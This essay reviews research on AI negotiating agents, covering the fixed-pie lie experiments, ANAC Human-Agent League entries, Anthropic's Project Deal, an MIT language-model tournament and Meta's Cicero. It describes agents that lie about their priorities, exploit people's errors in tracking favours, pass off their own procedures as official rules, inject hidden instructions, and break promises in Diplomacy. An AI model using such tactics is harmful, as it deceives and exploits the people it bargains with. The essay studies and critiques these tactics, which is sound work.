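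The agent asks whichever question most reduces the worst loss it could suffer from guessing the person's preferences wrong, and makes an offer once that loss is small enough. Suppose it likes pears best, then bananas, then apples, and there is one of each to divide. It learns that the person prefers apples to bananas, which leaves three possible rankings. If apples are the person's favourite, the agent can give them the apple and keep the pear and the banana. Because the agent claims to share the person's ranking, this looks like 3 points each, but the agent's share is really worth 5. If the person likes pears best, the same offer looks unfair and they will turn it down.

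Gratch and colleagues simulated negotiations over five issues that the two sides ranked in opposite order. They compared the fixed-pie lie, in which an agent claims to want the same things as the other party, with two other strategies. One agent also misrepresented its wishes, choosing whatever statements would be least useful to the other party, and the other was honest and as helpful as possible. The agents asked between one and ten questions, then made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Both deceptive strategies beat honesty when the agent asked only a few questions. The fixed-pie lie did best once the agent knew the other party's whole ranking, but honesty earned more at some points in between.

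The simulated opponent always told the truth and accepted any offer that looked fair. The results therefore show how much an agent gains from the lie against someone who behaves as the theory assumes, but not whether real people behave that way.

### What people made of the offer

Gratch and colleagues asked 75 Mechanical Turk workers to imagine a negotiation over a basket of fruit. Each worker read a dialogue between themselves and an invented opponent. The dialogues all ended with the same offer and differed only in what the opponent revealed about its own wishes. The workers said whether they would accept the offer, and rated the offer and the opponent from 1 to 5.

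| What the opponent revealed | Would accept | Fairness | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim to share the person's priorities | 88% | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Its true priorities | 58% | 2.81 | 3.12 | 3.04 |
| Nothing | 56% | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.19 |

The lying opponent differed significantly from each of the others in acceptance and fairness. The differences in satisfaction fell just short of significance, and trust barely differed. People who knew the opponent's true wishes could see that there was more value to divide than it seemed and that the opponent was keeping most of the extra. When the opponent lied, the same offer looked like an even split.

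Since the offer was identical, an agent making it would earn about 50% more by lying, because fewer people would refuse. The toughest Facebook bot, by contrast, earned more per deal but lost many of its deals. The lower refusal rate is also good evidence that people judge an offer both by what they get and by what they think the other side is getting.

Gratch and colleagues conclude that people even preferred the deceptive strategy to honesty. That goes too far, because their honest opponent made a greedy offer, and nobody in the experiment saw one propose the fair deal, as a sensible honest agent would. In the gold-and-lamps example, an agent that lies and gets its 13 points from 88 per cent of people averages 11.4. An honest agent that offers the 12-point trade does better if more than about 95 per cent of people accept, which seems plausible. Lying has a clearer advantage when the stakes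 are like those in the fruit basket example, where the liar gets 30 dollars' worth instead of 20.

People also had no money at stake in the experiment, so they lost nothing by refusing an unfair offer. With real money, more people might have accepted the honest but greedy offer, and the agent would have gained less by lying.

The group then tested the lie in live negotiations in *Fixed-pie Lie in Action* (Nazari, Lucas and Gratch, 2017), with two studies on IAGO, a website where people bargain with an animated agent. The agent that told the lie won more points, and people still saw it as fair and honest. This is stronger evidence than the imagined fruit basket study, because people could haggle and the agent had to maintain the lie while they did.

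In the second study, the researchers looked at how far such an agent could push for more. It still won a lot of points, but left people dissatisfied, and the researchers doubted that it would succeed in the long run.

The last row of the gold-and-lamps table suggests one reason. Once an agent takes more than its claimed priorities can justify, the deal looks bad even to someone who believes the claim. People can therefore be unhappy with a deal without noticing the lie. Those in the second study may have noticed only that their opponent was greedy.

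A person who suspects the lie can test it with a swap. Suppose the agent holds four lamps and a bar, and the person offers it another bar in exchange for two of the lamps. If the agent valued gold at 3 and lamps at 1, as it claims, it would gain a point and should agree. The lying agent would lose 5 points, so it has reason to refuse, and refusing would expose the lie. If it agrees, the person loses only one point. Gratch and colleagues note more generally that a mismatch between what negotiators say and what they offer can be a good sign of deception. They hoped to use their lying agents in a tutoring system, so that students could practise spotting such tactics.

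Their analysis also assumed that people accept whatever information the agent volunteers. A person could instead ask directly whether the agent prefers apples to oranges. Gratch and colleagues suggest that an agent might dodge the question by saying that it likes bananas better than pears, which may be true but is still misleading.

In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2016) studied people who used true statements to mislead other people in negotiations. These negotiators tended to claim more value than truthful ones, but they also risked more impasses and damage to their reputations. People judged the tactic especially harshly when it was used to answer a direct question.

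### What people will let an agent do for them

In Gratch's experiments, the researchers decided that the agent would lie. In everyday use, the person the agent bargains for may make that choice. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked how willing people are to let an agent lie for them, and whether their own negotiating experience affects that willingness.

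People rated 17 tactics from 1, "I would never authorize this", to 7, "I would certainly authorize this". One of them, misrepresenting one's goals and interests to strengthen one's position, is quite close to the fixed-pie lie. Across three studies, outright misrepresentation averaged 3.5 to 3.8. Withholding information averaged 5.1 to 5.2, about the same as tough bargaining.

Mell and colleagues combined misrepresentation, withholding and strategic displays of anger or disappointment into a single, broad "deception" score. Withholding is the part people accept most readily, and keeping quiet about one's limits is only hard bargaining, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that someone would let an agent lie.

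In the first study, 741 Mechanical Turk workers imagined negotiating over something important, such as a car or a house. The researchers randomly assigned them to imagine either negotiating themselves or programming an agent to do it. Those programming an agent scored 4.17 on willingness to deceive and the others 3.86, a small but statistically significant difference. People with more negotiating experience were also more willing to deceive when they imagined bargaining for themselves, but among those programming an agent, novices were about as willing as experts.

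This contradicts earlier research by Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Gratch, in which people who programmed an agent treated others more fairly than people who bargained directly. Mell and colleagues think the difference may lie in the instructions. De Melo's participants had to specify how the agent would respond to every possible offer, so they may have thought harder about fairness than people who approved a general tactic, which is easier to rationalise.

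A second study with 173 people found a gap in the same direction, 4.00 to 3.74, but it was not statistically significant. More experienced negotiators again accepted more deception. They also remembered their negotiations as more pleasant, although the researchers had expected bad experiences to explain their acceptance of deception. Unpleasant experiences predicted more willingness to deceive only among people with the same amount of negotiating experience.

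The third study tested whether negotiating with an agent changed the instructions people gave their own agent. Each participant filled in the list as instructions for their agent, spent ten minutes dividing 20 items with an agent that supposedly belonged to another participant, and then filled in the list again. Higher scores earned more tickets in a prize lottery. *Welcome to the Real World* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch, 2018) had already reported some of the study's results.

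The researchers designed four opponents. Two were tough negotiators that opened by demanding nearly everything and then made smaller and smaller concessions. The other two made fair offers throughout. In each pair, one agent was polite and the other rude. When told that its offer sucked, the rude agent that made fair offers replied, "Well, so does your face!" None of the four lied or withheld information, and all answered questions about their preferences truthfully.

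| Opponent | Agent's average points | Person's average points | Person's deception score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 36.6 | 24.7 | 4.10, 4.32 |
| Fair | 32.0 | 30.0 | 4.30, 3.99 |

The tough agents outscored people by about 12 points without deceiving anyone, compared with 2 points for the fair agents. The two sides' combined score was almost the same in both cases, so nearly all of the tough agents' gains were points that people lost. Rudeness did not significantly affect either side's points.

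People who had faced a tough agent became more willing to have their own agent deceive than people who had faced a fair one, even after the researchers accounted for the points people had earned. The fall in willingness after a fair negotiation, from 4.30 to 3.99, was statistically significant, but the rise after a tough one, from 4.10 to 4.32, was not significant by itself. Mell and colleagues conclude that a single tough negotiation can push people towards deception, but it is safer to conclude that a fair one made people less willing to deceive.

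The unequal group sizes also weaken the comparison. The researchers excluded 45 people who failed an attention check or ran out of time during the negotiation, which left 110 who had faced a tough agent and only 80 who had faced a fair one. Random assignment should have produced groups of roughly equal size. If negotiations with fair agents ran out of time more often, the people who remained in the two groups may have differed before they negotiated. Dropping negotiations that ran out of time may also inflate the agents' scores, as leaving out impasses does.

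### Whether people notice that they lost

Someone who sends an agent to bargain for them sees even less of the negotiation than someone who bargains against one, so they have less to go on when judging the result. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with the company's own Claude models. Only agents bargained in this experiment, so it bears on whether people can tell when they have done badly, but not on whether an AI outbargains people.

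In December 2025, Claude briefly interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents advertised real belongings on the company's Slack, haggled and closed deals without checking with the employees.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and nobody knew which model they had. Staff later exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus runs.

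Opus got better prices whether it was buying or selling. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Haiku sold one broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

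Anthropic attributes the gap to model quality and reports no evidence that Opus deceived anyone to get it. In one case, Opus started at $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several interested buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku started at $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its prices or its chance of selling.

After the trading, Anthropic showed people the results of all four runs and asked for their opinions. On a scale where 4 was fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. People rated their satisfaction with Opus's deals about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku got them.

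Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, but the fairness ratings are weaker evidence for this than they look. Anthropic describes the scale as running from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If those parties were the buyer and the seller, Opus sellers who charged too much and Opus buyers who paid too little would pull the average in opposite directions. These effects could cancel out even if people had noticed both.

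The ranking avoids this problem, but 28 people are too few to settle much. The result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of them had preferred the Opus run. The 17 to 11 split could have occurred whether nobody noticed anything or a fair number of people did.

People were also ranking whole bundles of goods. They bought and sold about three items each per run, so Haiku's worse prices cost them roughly 15 dollars in total. Whether they liked what their agent had bought could easily matter more. For example, one employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

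Still, people could compare prices, since everyone saw all four sets of results, but they couldn't see how far the other side would have gone. In Gratch and colleagues' fruit basket negotiation, knowing what the opponent really wanted led 42 per cent of people to refuse an offer that only 12 per cent refused when the opponent lied. A seller who learns that her bike sold for 38 dollars doesn't know that the buyer would have paid 65 unless someone tells her.

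## Competitions between negotiating agents and people

Sarit Kraus's group at Bar-Ilan University built some of the best-known early agents for bargaining with people. One of them, QOAgent, chose offers by weighing their value to itself against the chance that the other side would accept them. A later one, KBAgent, used records of past negotiations with other people to estimate what a new person would accept. In *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate with Humans?* (2010), Raz Lin and Kraus reviewed such agents and concluded that they could bargain proficiently with people, in some tests matching or beating them. But research teams mostly tested their agents on their own scenarios with their own volunteers, which made it hard to compare agents from different teams.

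The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has given every agent the same task since 2010. Agents at first bargained only against each other. In 2017 the competition added a Human-Agent League, in which research groups submit agents and the organisers have each one bargain with paid volunteers. The results show which tactics earn agents the most points against people, and what people think of the agent afterwards. They cannot show whether people would have done better against a human, because the organisers did not have people bargain with each other.

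### Bargaining on IAGO

The league began on IAGO (Interactive Arbitration Guide Online), the website on which Gratch's group also tested the fixed-pie lie. A person using it sees the items to divide, a portrait of the agent and a chat window. In *Grumpy & Pinocchio*, Mell and Gratch (2017) write that they wanted to copy the loose back-and-forth of human bargaining, which most earlier platforms had simplified away.

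Offers on IAGO can cover some of the items and leave the rest undecided. These partial agreements aren't binding, so an agent may go back on them, and only a final agreement that divides everything counts. Both sides can also state their preferences, such as liking iron more than bananas, or ask about the other side's, such as whether they like spices best. People pick their messages from a menu, while agents in the league can write whatever their designers want, so a person who doubts an agent's claim can't question it in their own words.

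Emotions are sent through a separate channel. People send emojis, and an agent's portrait also changes when it displays an emotion. A designer can script an agent to display anger purely to win a concession, even if nothing in its calculations corresponds to anger. Agents also receive a signal when the person starts putting together an offer, so they can wait or interrupt before a bad offer arrives.

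In Mell and Gratch's demonstration game, a person and an agent divide five shipments of spices, five of bananas, five bars of gold and five bars of iron. In that order, each item is worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to the person, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the agent. If each side takes the two goods it values more, both score 35, for a total of 70. If they split every good as evenly as possible, the total is only about 50. The organisers of the league call the two sides' combined score the "joint points", and use it to measure how well they found trades that benefit both.

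The league's own task was harder because the two sides partly wanted the same things. It had four issues, with three, two, six and three items. Both sides valued the six-item issue most, but each preferred a different three-item issue, which left room for a trade. Each side also had a fallback if they reached no deal (a BATNA).

The organisers recruited about 25 US residents on Mechanical Turk for each agent, and each person faced only one agent. They paid everyone a fixed amount and gave out lottery tickets for points, with 10-dollar prizes. The designers did not know the items or their values in advance, only that each side would score the same total if it got everything.

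After the talks, people answered three questions on seven-point scales: how satisfied they were with the agreement, how much they liked their opponent, and whether they would negotiate with it again. The organisers combined the answers into a likeability rating.

### The first league: a liar and a bully

In the 2017 competition, each person had one ten-minute negotiation, and the organisers gave separate prizes for points and for likeability. *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) compares the five entries with Pinocchio, the organisers' own baseline agent.

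| Agent | How it bargained | Result compared with Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|
| LyingAgent | Pretended to want the same items as the person, in a friendly tone | 9.64 more points, the highest score |
| Cena | Opened by demanding 90% of the value, conceded slowly, used tough words and negative emotions | 6.86 more points, second |
| Wotan | Opened high but conceded faster, in a neutral tone | 1.18 lower in likeability, the best-liked entry |
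| Elphaba | Mixed anger, happiness and sadness, depending on how consistent the person's statements seemed | 1.47 lower in likeability |
| Murphy | Assumed the worst about the person's preferences and made occasional jokes | Less liked |

Pinocchio was an easy opponent because it made offers only in reply to other offers, gave away items one at a time in fair portions, and showed only positive emotions. The leads in the table therefore measure how much more an agent can get than a very accommodating one. The difference between LyingAgent and Cena was not statistically significant, so the league did not establish that lying works better than browbeating.

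LyingAgent ended up with close to 70 per cent of the points while its partners thought they were getting a fair deal, which is the purpose of the fixed-pie lie. For every other agent, people's ratings fell as its share of the points rose, and this trend was statistically significant for Cena and Wotan. LyingAgent's ratings rose slightly with its share, but not significantly.

LyingAgent's scores also fit the idea that its lie depends on accurate information about the person. The agent tended to score less when it made more offers, unless the person had told it a lot about their preferences, in which case making many offers helped. This evidence is weak because it comes from only 21 people, and those who talk freely about their preferences may also be easier to bargain with.

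LyingAgent's win was also not an independent test of the fixed-pie lie, because the agent came from Zahra Nazari, who had helped develop the lie at the institute that also supplied two of the league's organisers. The agents differed in so many ways that the results can't show how much of LyingAgent's lead came from the lie. Including an otherwise identical version that told the truth would have settled that. Mell and colleagues report only the agents' points and their share of the total, not people's average points.

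The organisers suspected that both winning tactics were short-sighted, because someone who has just lost to a bully, or has realised that they were deceived, should bargain harder the next time. So for 2018 they had each person face the same agent three times.

### Winning by trading favours

The 2018 league consisted of three consecutive seven-minute negotiations. They had the same structure as in 2017, but the issues came in a different order each time. Mell, Gratch and colleagues (2019), in *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff*, report that the organisers gave prizes for points alone. They reasoned that if being disliked reduced an agent's points in later negotiations, its total would already reflect that effect.

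Five of the ten entries came from Bar-Ilan, and the rest came from two Chinese universities and one Scottish one. Many were conciliatory. Glinda relied on friendliness, and XDS looked for deals that suited both sides. Morty stalled during the first game to learn about its partner and then adjusted how fast it conceded. Athena held firm against aggressive people and cooperated with passive ones. In the first half of each game, Emma counted the items it was offered and ignored their value. Emma came last, with 68.35 points over the three games.

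The average agent scored 76.96 points and Pinocchio 72.82. The winner, Equalist, scored 89.72, significantly more than second-place XDS. It also had the largest lead over its human partners. Again, Mell and colleagues don't report how many points the people earned.

Equalist's designers had it trade favours across games. It offered the person a very good deal in the first game in return for a very good deal in the second, then bargained hard in the third to pull ahead. The third figure for Equalist below is its total minus the figures for the first two games.

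| Average points | First game | Second game | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalist | 24.5 | 36.1 | 29.1 |
| All agents | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.9 |

Equalist seems to have received a large favour in return for a small one. In the first game, when it was supposed to be generous, it scored only 0.3 points less than the average agent, and in the second it scored 9.4 points more. The person may still have gained a lot from the first game, since a favour can benefit the receiver by more than the giver gives up. Without people's scores, we cannot tell how uneven the exchange was.

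Mell and colleagues suggest that people understand that a favour should be returned but have trouble keeping track of how much they owe. If so, Equalist's win would come close to exploitation, because it would depend on a predictable error in people's judgement. But this explanation is a guess, because nobody asked participants how large they thought the first favour was or whether they thought they had repaid it. They may have noticed that they were giving back more than they got and not minded, since only a few lottery tickets were at stake.

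The toughness in the third game also worked in Equalist's favour because there was no fourth game in which people could retaliate. The organisers wanted repeated talks to punish short-sighted behaviour, but when the number of games is fixed, such behaviour goes unpunished in the last one. An agent that bargains with the same customer for years has no obvious last game in which to stop being nice.

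The 2018 league didn't show how the 2017 tactics would work over several games. None of the eight entries that Mell and colleagues describe relied on the fixed-pie lie. Agents as a group scored about as well in the second and third games as in the first, so there was no general backlash against them.

### Liking an agent that wins

In 2018, an agent's likeability score was the sum of its ratings over the three games, with a maximum of 21. Glinda scored highest, at 17.7, and Quirinal, which looked mainly for mutually beneficial deals, scored lowest, at 12.2. Pinocchio scored 15.8, above the average of 14.4.

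Across the 240 participants, those who lost by more liked their agent less, which is the simplest form of the trade-off between likeability and success. This is unsurprising because one of the three likeability questions asked how satisfied people were with the agreement. For the same joint points, a bigger lead for the agent leaves the person with fewer points, whatever they think of the agent's manner. With 60 joint points, a person who trails by 10 has 25, and one who trails by 20 has 20.

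People also liked an agent more when the two of them had found more joint points. Mell and colleagues report that when the two sides had found the trades that benefit both, people disliked agents that won by a lot and liked agents that won by a little. When the two sides had missed those trades, winning by more did not make an agent less liked. The paper's results section reports that a larger lead went with higher likeability in this case, but its discussion reports no correlation.

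With joint points held constant, each extra point of the agent's lead lowers the person's score by half a point, whether the joint total is high or low. Yet in the talks with low totals, a growing lead didn't lower people's opinion of the agent.

Mell and colleagues offer two explanations. People who never found the good trades may not have realised that they were losing, or they may have realised it but cared less about fairness because there had been no extra value for the agent to take. The first explanation fits the fruit-basket study by Gratch and colleagues, where knowing the other side's real wishes led more people to refuse. Finding a good trade usually requires learning what the other side values, which also lets people work out who got the better deal.

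A third possibility is that the people differed. Someone who isn't paying much attention may miss the trades, accept a poor deal and still give the agent good ratings. Such differences could produce the pattern even if the deal didn't affect anyone's view of the agent. The organisers didn't control which people found the trades, so the data can't separate these explanations. Mell and colleagues call their results exploratory.

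If the finding holds, people may not punish an agent that takes too much. An agent trying to both score highly and be liked would do best to leave some trades undiscovered, so the person would lose points from both the lopsided split and the missed trades. Mell and colleagues think Equalist succeeded in roughly this way. It aimed for lopsided deals within each game without looking for much extra value, and it made its trades between games, where people found it harder to compare what each side was getting. This does not seem to have made it less likeable.

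### Agents that made their own rules

For 2019, the organisers changed the task to make a large trade possible between the first and third games. Each person again played three seven-minute games against the same agent, and at least 25 people faced each agent. *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) reports that two entries stood out for their high scores, but neither succeeded through clever trading.

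Draft, an agent by a team at the University of Tulsa, made people describe their preferences in a fixed order before bargaining. Dona, by a team from two Israeli colleges, changed the interface and told people to answer its questions with the emoji buttons. People complied with both agents, which therefore avoided a weakness that had hurt the performance of the 2017 entries, most of which made little use of what people said about their preferences.

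It is unclear whether this counts as exploitation. Asking for information before making an offer is just firm bargaining, but an agent that lets people think its questions are part of the official rules creates a false belief, which may lead them to reveal things they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Aydoğan and colleagues don't report what people thought was going on. They concluded that humans are inclined to accept changes of procedure made by an automated partner, and that a negotiation needs a clear procedure that agents can't manipulate. They announced that the next edition would fix the interface at the start.

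### The 2025 pilot and the 2026 league

The league used IAGO until 2022. It returned as a pilot in August 2025 at IJCAI, an AI conference in Montreal, with people rather than agents as the contestants. According to ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025), 27 attendees bargained against agents for a prize of up to 1,000 dollars. The agent made the first offer, and the person could accept it, make a counter-offer or end the talks. A negotiation failed if it reached five minutes or a hundred offers without agreement.

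| Scenario | Negotiations | Average score | Best score | Ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 446 | 36.5 | 100 | 49% |
| Island survival tools | 477 | 30.9 | 93.9 | 47% |
| Groceries | 529 | 29.8 | 97.9 | 40% |

More than half of the negotiations failed, a higher failure rate than in any of the 2017 tests of people against the Facebook bots. The scoring rewarded people for walking away, so this does not show that the agents were especially stubborn. Only a person's best three results in each scenario counted, so an ordinary deal was worth nothing to someone who already had three better ones, and a failure lost them only time. The two winners, Hossein Savari and Shota Takayama, negotiated 177 and 203 times, but at most nine results counted towards each score. The five highest-ranked people accounted for 57 per cent of all the negotiations.

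These people were also unusual. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' report, names Takayama as the developer of an agent that tied for first place in that year's supply-chain contest between agents. The report calls the pilot a rare benchmark of how agents perform against human negotiators. But its table ranks the people and gives no scores for the agents, so it shows mainly that experts with unlimited attempts can eventually get nearly everything from the agents.

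The 2026 edition went back to ranking agents. In its *Call for Submissions*, ANAC replaced IAGO with a new platform that shows people charts of how much each offer is worth to them, to encourage rational behaviour. The two sides take turns making offers, which can include free text, so designers can build an agent around a language model. The organisers planned to judge agents by the points they earned against people and by how people perceived them.

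They also planned an optional first round in which agents would face language models simulating human negotiators with different personalities. The Facebook bots learned their stubbornness from a simulated partner, which is a reason to be wary of this plan. The round could eliminate agents that negotiate well with people and keep those that negotiate well with language models. Crowd-sourced human negotiators were to decide the later rounds, which limits the damage but can't bring back agents already eliminated.

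ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) reports that the league ended on 20 August 2026 in Bremen, with winners for individual advantage and subjective evaluation. Nineteen agents had qualified for the official competition. The same page has a leaderboard in which the top agent scores 5,948 and the default agent 2,500, but it seems to come from the automated tournaments that ANAC runs during the season, so it is not evidence of how any agent did against people.

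To study deception and ways to counter it, Aydoğan and colleagues announced an ANAC contest between agents that would reward each agent for its deals and for how well it misled its opponent. For 2027, ANAC (2026) has added a league in which an agent and a person form a team against a third party, which is one way people may use such agents.

### What a tournament between language models can tell us

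In a much larger competition, AI agents bargained only with each other. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which the journal PNAS published in 2026, a team at MIT invited people to write prompts instructing language models how to negotiate. The resulting agents held more than 180,000 negotiations in several scenarios. This was enough to detect effects that the Human-Agent League, with its 25 people per agent, would probably miss.

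Warm agents did better on all the main measures, including deals reached, points earned and how the other side felt about the negotiation. Dominant agents were good at claiming value, but their style was associated with long conversations, which often ended in impasse. The toughest Facebook bot had a similar problem.

In the 2017 Human-Agent League, however, Cena's browbeating earned significantly more points than Pinocchio's friendliness. The two results are compatible if people in that league rarely walked out. They had only ten minutes and one negotiation, and because their payment was fixed, they had little reason to fight over the last few points. The number of impasses for each agent would show whether this explanation is right, but Mell and colleagues don't report it.

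It is also hard to tell from the MIT data whether warmth causes success. Expressions of gratitude were associated with deals, but agents presumably say thank you when they have just been offered something good, so some of the warmth in the transcripts is probably a result of talks that were already going well. Comparing prompts written before the talks began avoids part of this problem, though a person who writes a warm prompt may also write a better one in other respects.

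Even if warmth does help against language models, it may help less against people, or for different reasons. Developers train these models to be helpful and agreeable, so a polite request may sway them more than it would sway someone selling a car. A model also doesn't get tired or offended, or need the money. But people in the Human-Agent League did respond to tone. The more messages the neutral Wotan sent, the more people liked it, while the more Cena sent, the less they liked it. The league doesn't show that being liked earned an agent more points.

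Some tactics in the MIT competition have no human equivalent. In prompt injection, for example, an agent hides instructions in its messages that the other side's model may obey, such as an order to reveal its limits. A person would find such a message odd. *Advancing AI Negotiations* gives the example of Walmart, which uses an automated platform to negotiate more supplier contracts than its staff could handle one by one. Prompt injection becomes a real risk for both companies if a supplier also uses an agent. When a person negotiates for the supplier, the experiments with people are a better guide than the competition, even though they are far smaller.

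## Cicero, a bot that negotiated with people in the game of Diplomacy

The agents in the Human-Agent League bargained with one person at a time over a short list of items. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, an agent that negotiated in free text with six people at once in the board game Diplomacy. It scored about twice as much as the people it played. Meta called it largely honest, but critics found broken promises in its transcripts. A later experiment suggests that it won mainly because it chose better moves.

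### Promises that bind nobody

Each player runs one of seven European powers and tries to capture supply centres, which make up 34 of the 75 regions on the map. Each turn, players exchange private one-to-one messages and then submit their orders simultaneously, so nobody can react to a betrayal until the next turn. An attack usually fails unless it has more support than the defence. Players can order their own units to support someone else's attack, and much of the negotiation is about this support.

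Nothing forces players to do what they agreed. England can promise to help Germany take Sweden and then attack Germany.

A player who captures 18 supply centres wins outright and scores 100 per cent. Most games end earlier. In the league that Cicero joined, each player's score in those games was proportional to the square of their number of centres, so a player with ten centres got four times as much as one with five. The seven scores always add up to 100 per cent, so the average is 14.3 per cent. Two allies can both gain from a deal, as in multi-issue bargaining, but only if the combined score of the other five players falls.

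### How Cicero chose its moves and its words

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, built Cicero from a planner that chose moves and a language model that wrote messages. The planner gave the language model an intent, which listed the planned moves for Cicero and the desired moves for the message's recipient. If the intent had Cicero moving into Bulgaria with Italy's support, the language model might write a message asking Italy for that support.

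The language model learned from 12.9 million messages that people had sent in 40,408 online games. The messages weren't labelled with the moves that players intended, so the researchers trained another model to infer those moves from the conversation. Lies in the training data would have led that model to learn the wrong connection between words and moves, so the team dropped the 5 per cent of turns that looked most deceptive, according to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. It found them by estimating how likely another player was to open the next turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn".

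The planner predicted what the other players would do. For each possible move, an imitation model estimated the probability *τ* that a person would make it after the conversation so far. A value model, trained by self-play, estimated the final score *v* that the move would lead to. In simplified form, the planner gave each move a probability proportional to *τ* × e^(*v*/*λ*). The larger *λ* is, the more the prediction follows what people usually do after such a conversation, rather than what scores the most points. The full calculation repeats this step many times because the value of each move depends on what everyone else does.

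Suppose England has promised not to attack Cicero, and the imitation model predicts a 90 per cent chance that it will keep its promise. If an attack would raise England's expected score by 5 percentage points, the predicted chance of an attack rises from 10 to about 15 per cent with *λ* at 0.1, and to 94 per cent with *λ* at 0.01. Cicero's planner used a range of values for *λ*, so it partly discounted any promise that the other player would profit from breaking.

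Cicero chose its own move by maximising *v* + 0.003 × ln *τ*, where *τ* was now the probability that a person in its position would make that move after the same conversation. The second term gave Cicero only a slight incentive to act as its messages implied. Even if a person would be 100 times as likely to keep a promise as to break it, Cicero would break it if doing so raised its expected final score by more than 0.003 × ln 100, or about 1.4 percentage points.

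Before sending a message, Cicero ran it through several filters. Sixteen classifiers that screened for nonsense together rejected 53 per cent of the drafts in the league games. Another filter rejected messages that made Cicero's planned move seem less likely, since these probably contradicted the plan. A third, designed to apply in about 15 per cent of cases, predicted how the recipient would respond to each of eight drafts and dropped the three that were worst for Cicero's score.

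### Forty games against people who did not know

Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Cicero sent 5,277 messages and had an average score of 25.8 per cent, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

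If Cicero takes 25.8 per cent of the points in a game, the six people share the remaining 74.2 per cent, an average of 12.4 per cent each. The average in a game between seven people is 14.3 per cent, so people score about 1.9 percentage points less on average when they play with Cicero. Any player who scores above average in Diplomacy, whether an AI or a strong human, leaves the others with fewer points than they would get if an average human took that seat.

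The players did not know they were facing a bot. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but the researchers did not reveal which games included Cicero until they had finished. They wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they feared that players would treat it differently if they knew, because in earlier games without messages some people had tried to identify the bot to attack it. No message sent during the 40 games suggested that anyone had noticed, although one player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game.

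### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, the first author of the 2017 Facebook experiment and a member of the Cicero team, said that the bot would never intentionally backstab. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* went further and described it as "totally honest".

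Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *AI Deception* after reading the game transcripts. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another exchange with England, it agreed to keep a zone free of troops but soon suggested to Germany that they attack England. Playing Austria in a different game, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.

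Meta's team, posting as MetaAI_Official in an online question session, acknowledged that Cicero did not always keep its promises because "it may change its mind about what moves to make". The team said that Cicero did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. The disagreement is therefore about which broken promises count as dishonest.

Cicero could easily change its plans because it recalculated its intent every time it sent or received a message, and it acted on the latest one at the end of the turn. Suppose Cicero, playing France, plans to help England and truthfully says so. Germany then proposes a joint attack on England that would bring Cicero more points, and Cicero switches to that plan. Nothing in the published design required Cicero to tell England. The filter that protected Cicero's score would also tend to remove such a warning, because England would use it to prepare a defence.

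Cicero's planner worked out moves for the current turn only. A model that imitated people filled in the intent for later turns, so a promise about next year reflected what a person might plan to do, not a plan of Cicero's own. To keep up with the fast games, the team ran the conversation with each player on a separate machine, so a message to England could be slightly out of date if Germany had just proposed something better. In a test, the filter for contradictory messages caught only 65 per cent of them, though the test included just 20.

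Changes of plan explain some of the cases that Park and colleagues found. In this case, however, they point out that Cicero had agreed on the invasion with Germany before it reassured England. The reassurance could still have come from an out-of-date message or a missed contradiction. It could also have been a promise about a later turn, because Cicero offered to help if an invasion happened and had not worked out what it would then do. The intent behind the message would show which explanation is right, but Park and colleagues judged the case from the transcript.

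Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or intentions. A single promise that Cicero planned to keep and later dropped does not meet this definition, because the belief it created was true at first, but a regular pattern of such promises does. Cicero's design made this pattern predictable, because the planner would drop a promise for a small gain and the filter made warnings less likely. People also break promises when their plans change, but they deceive an ally if they silently let the ally keep relying on a promise they have already abandoned.

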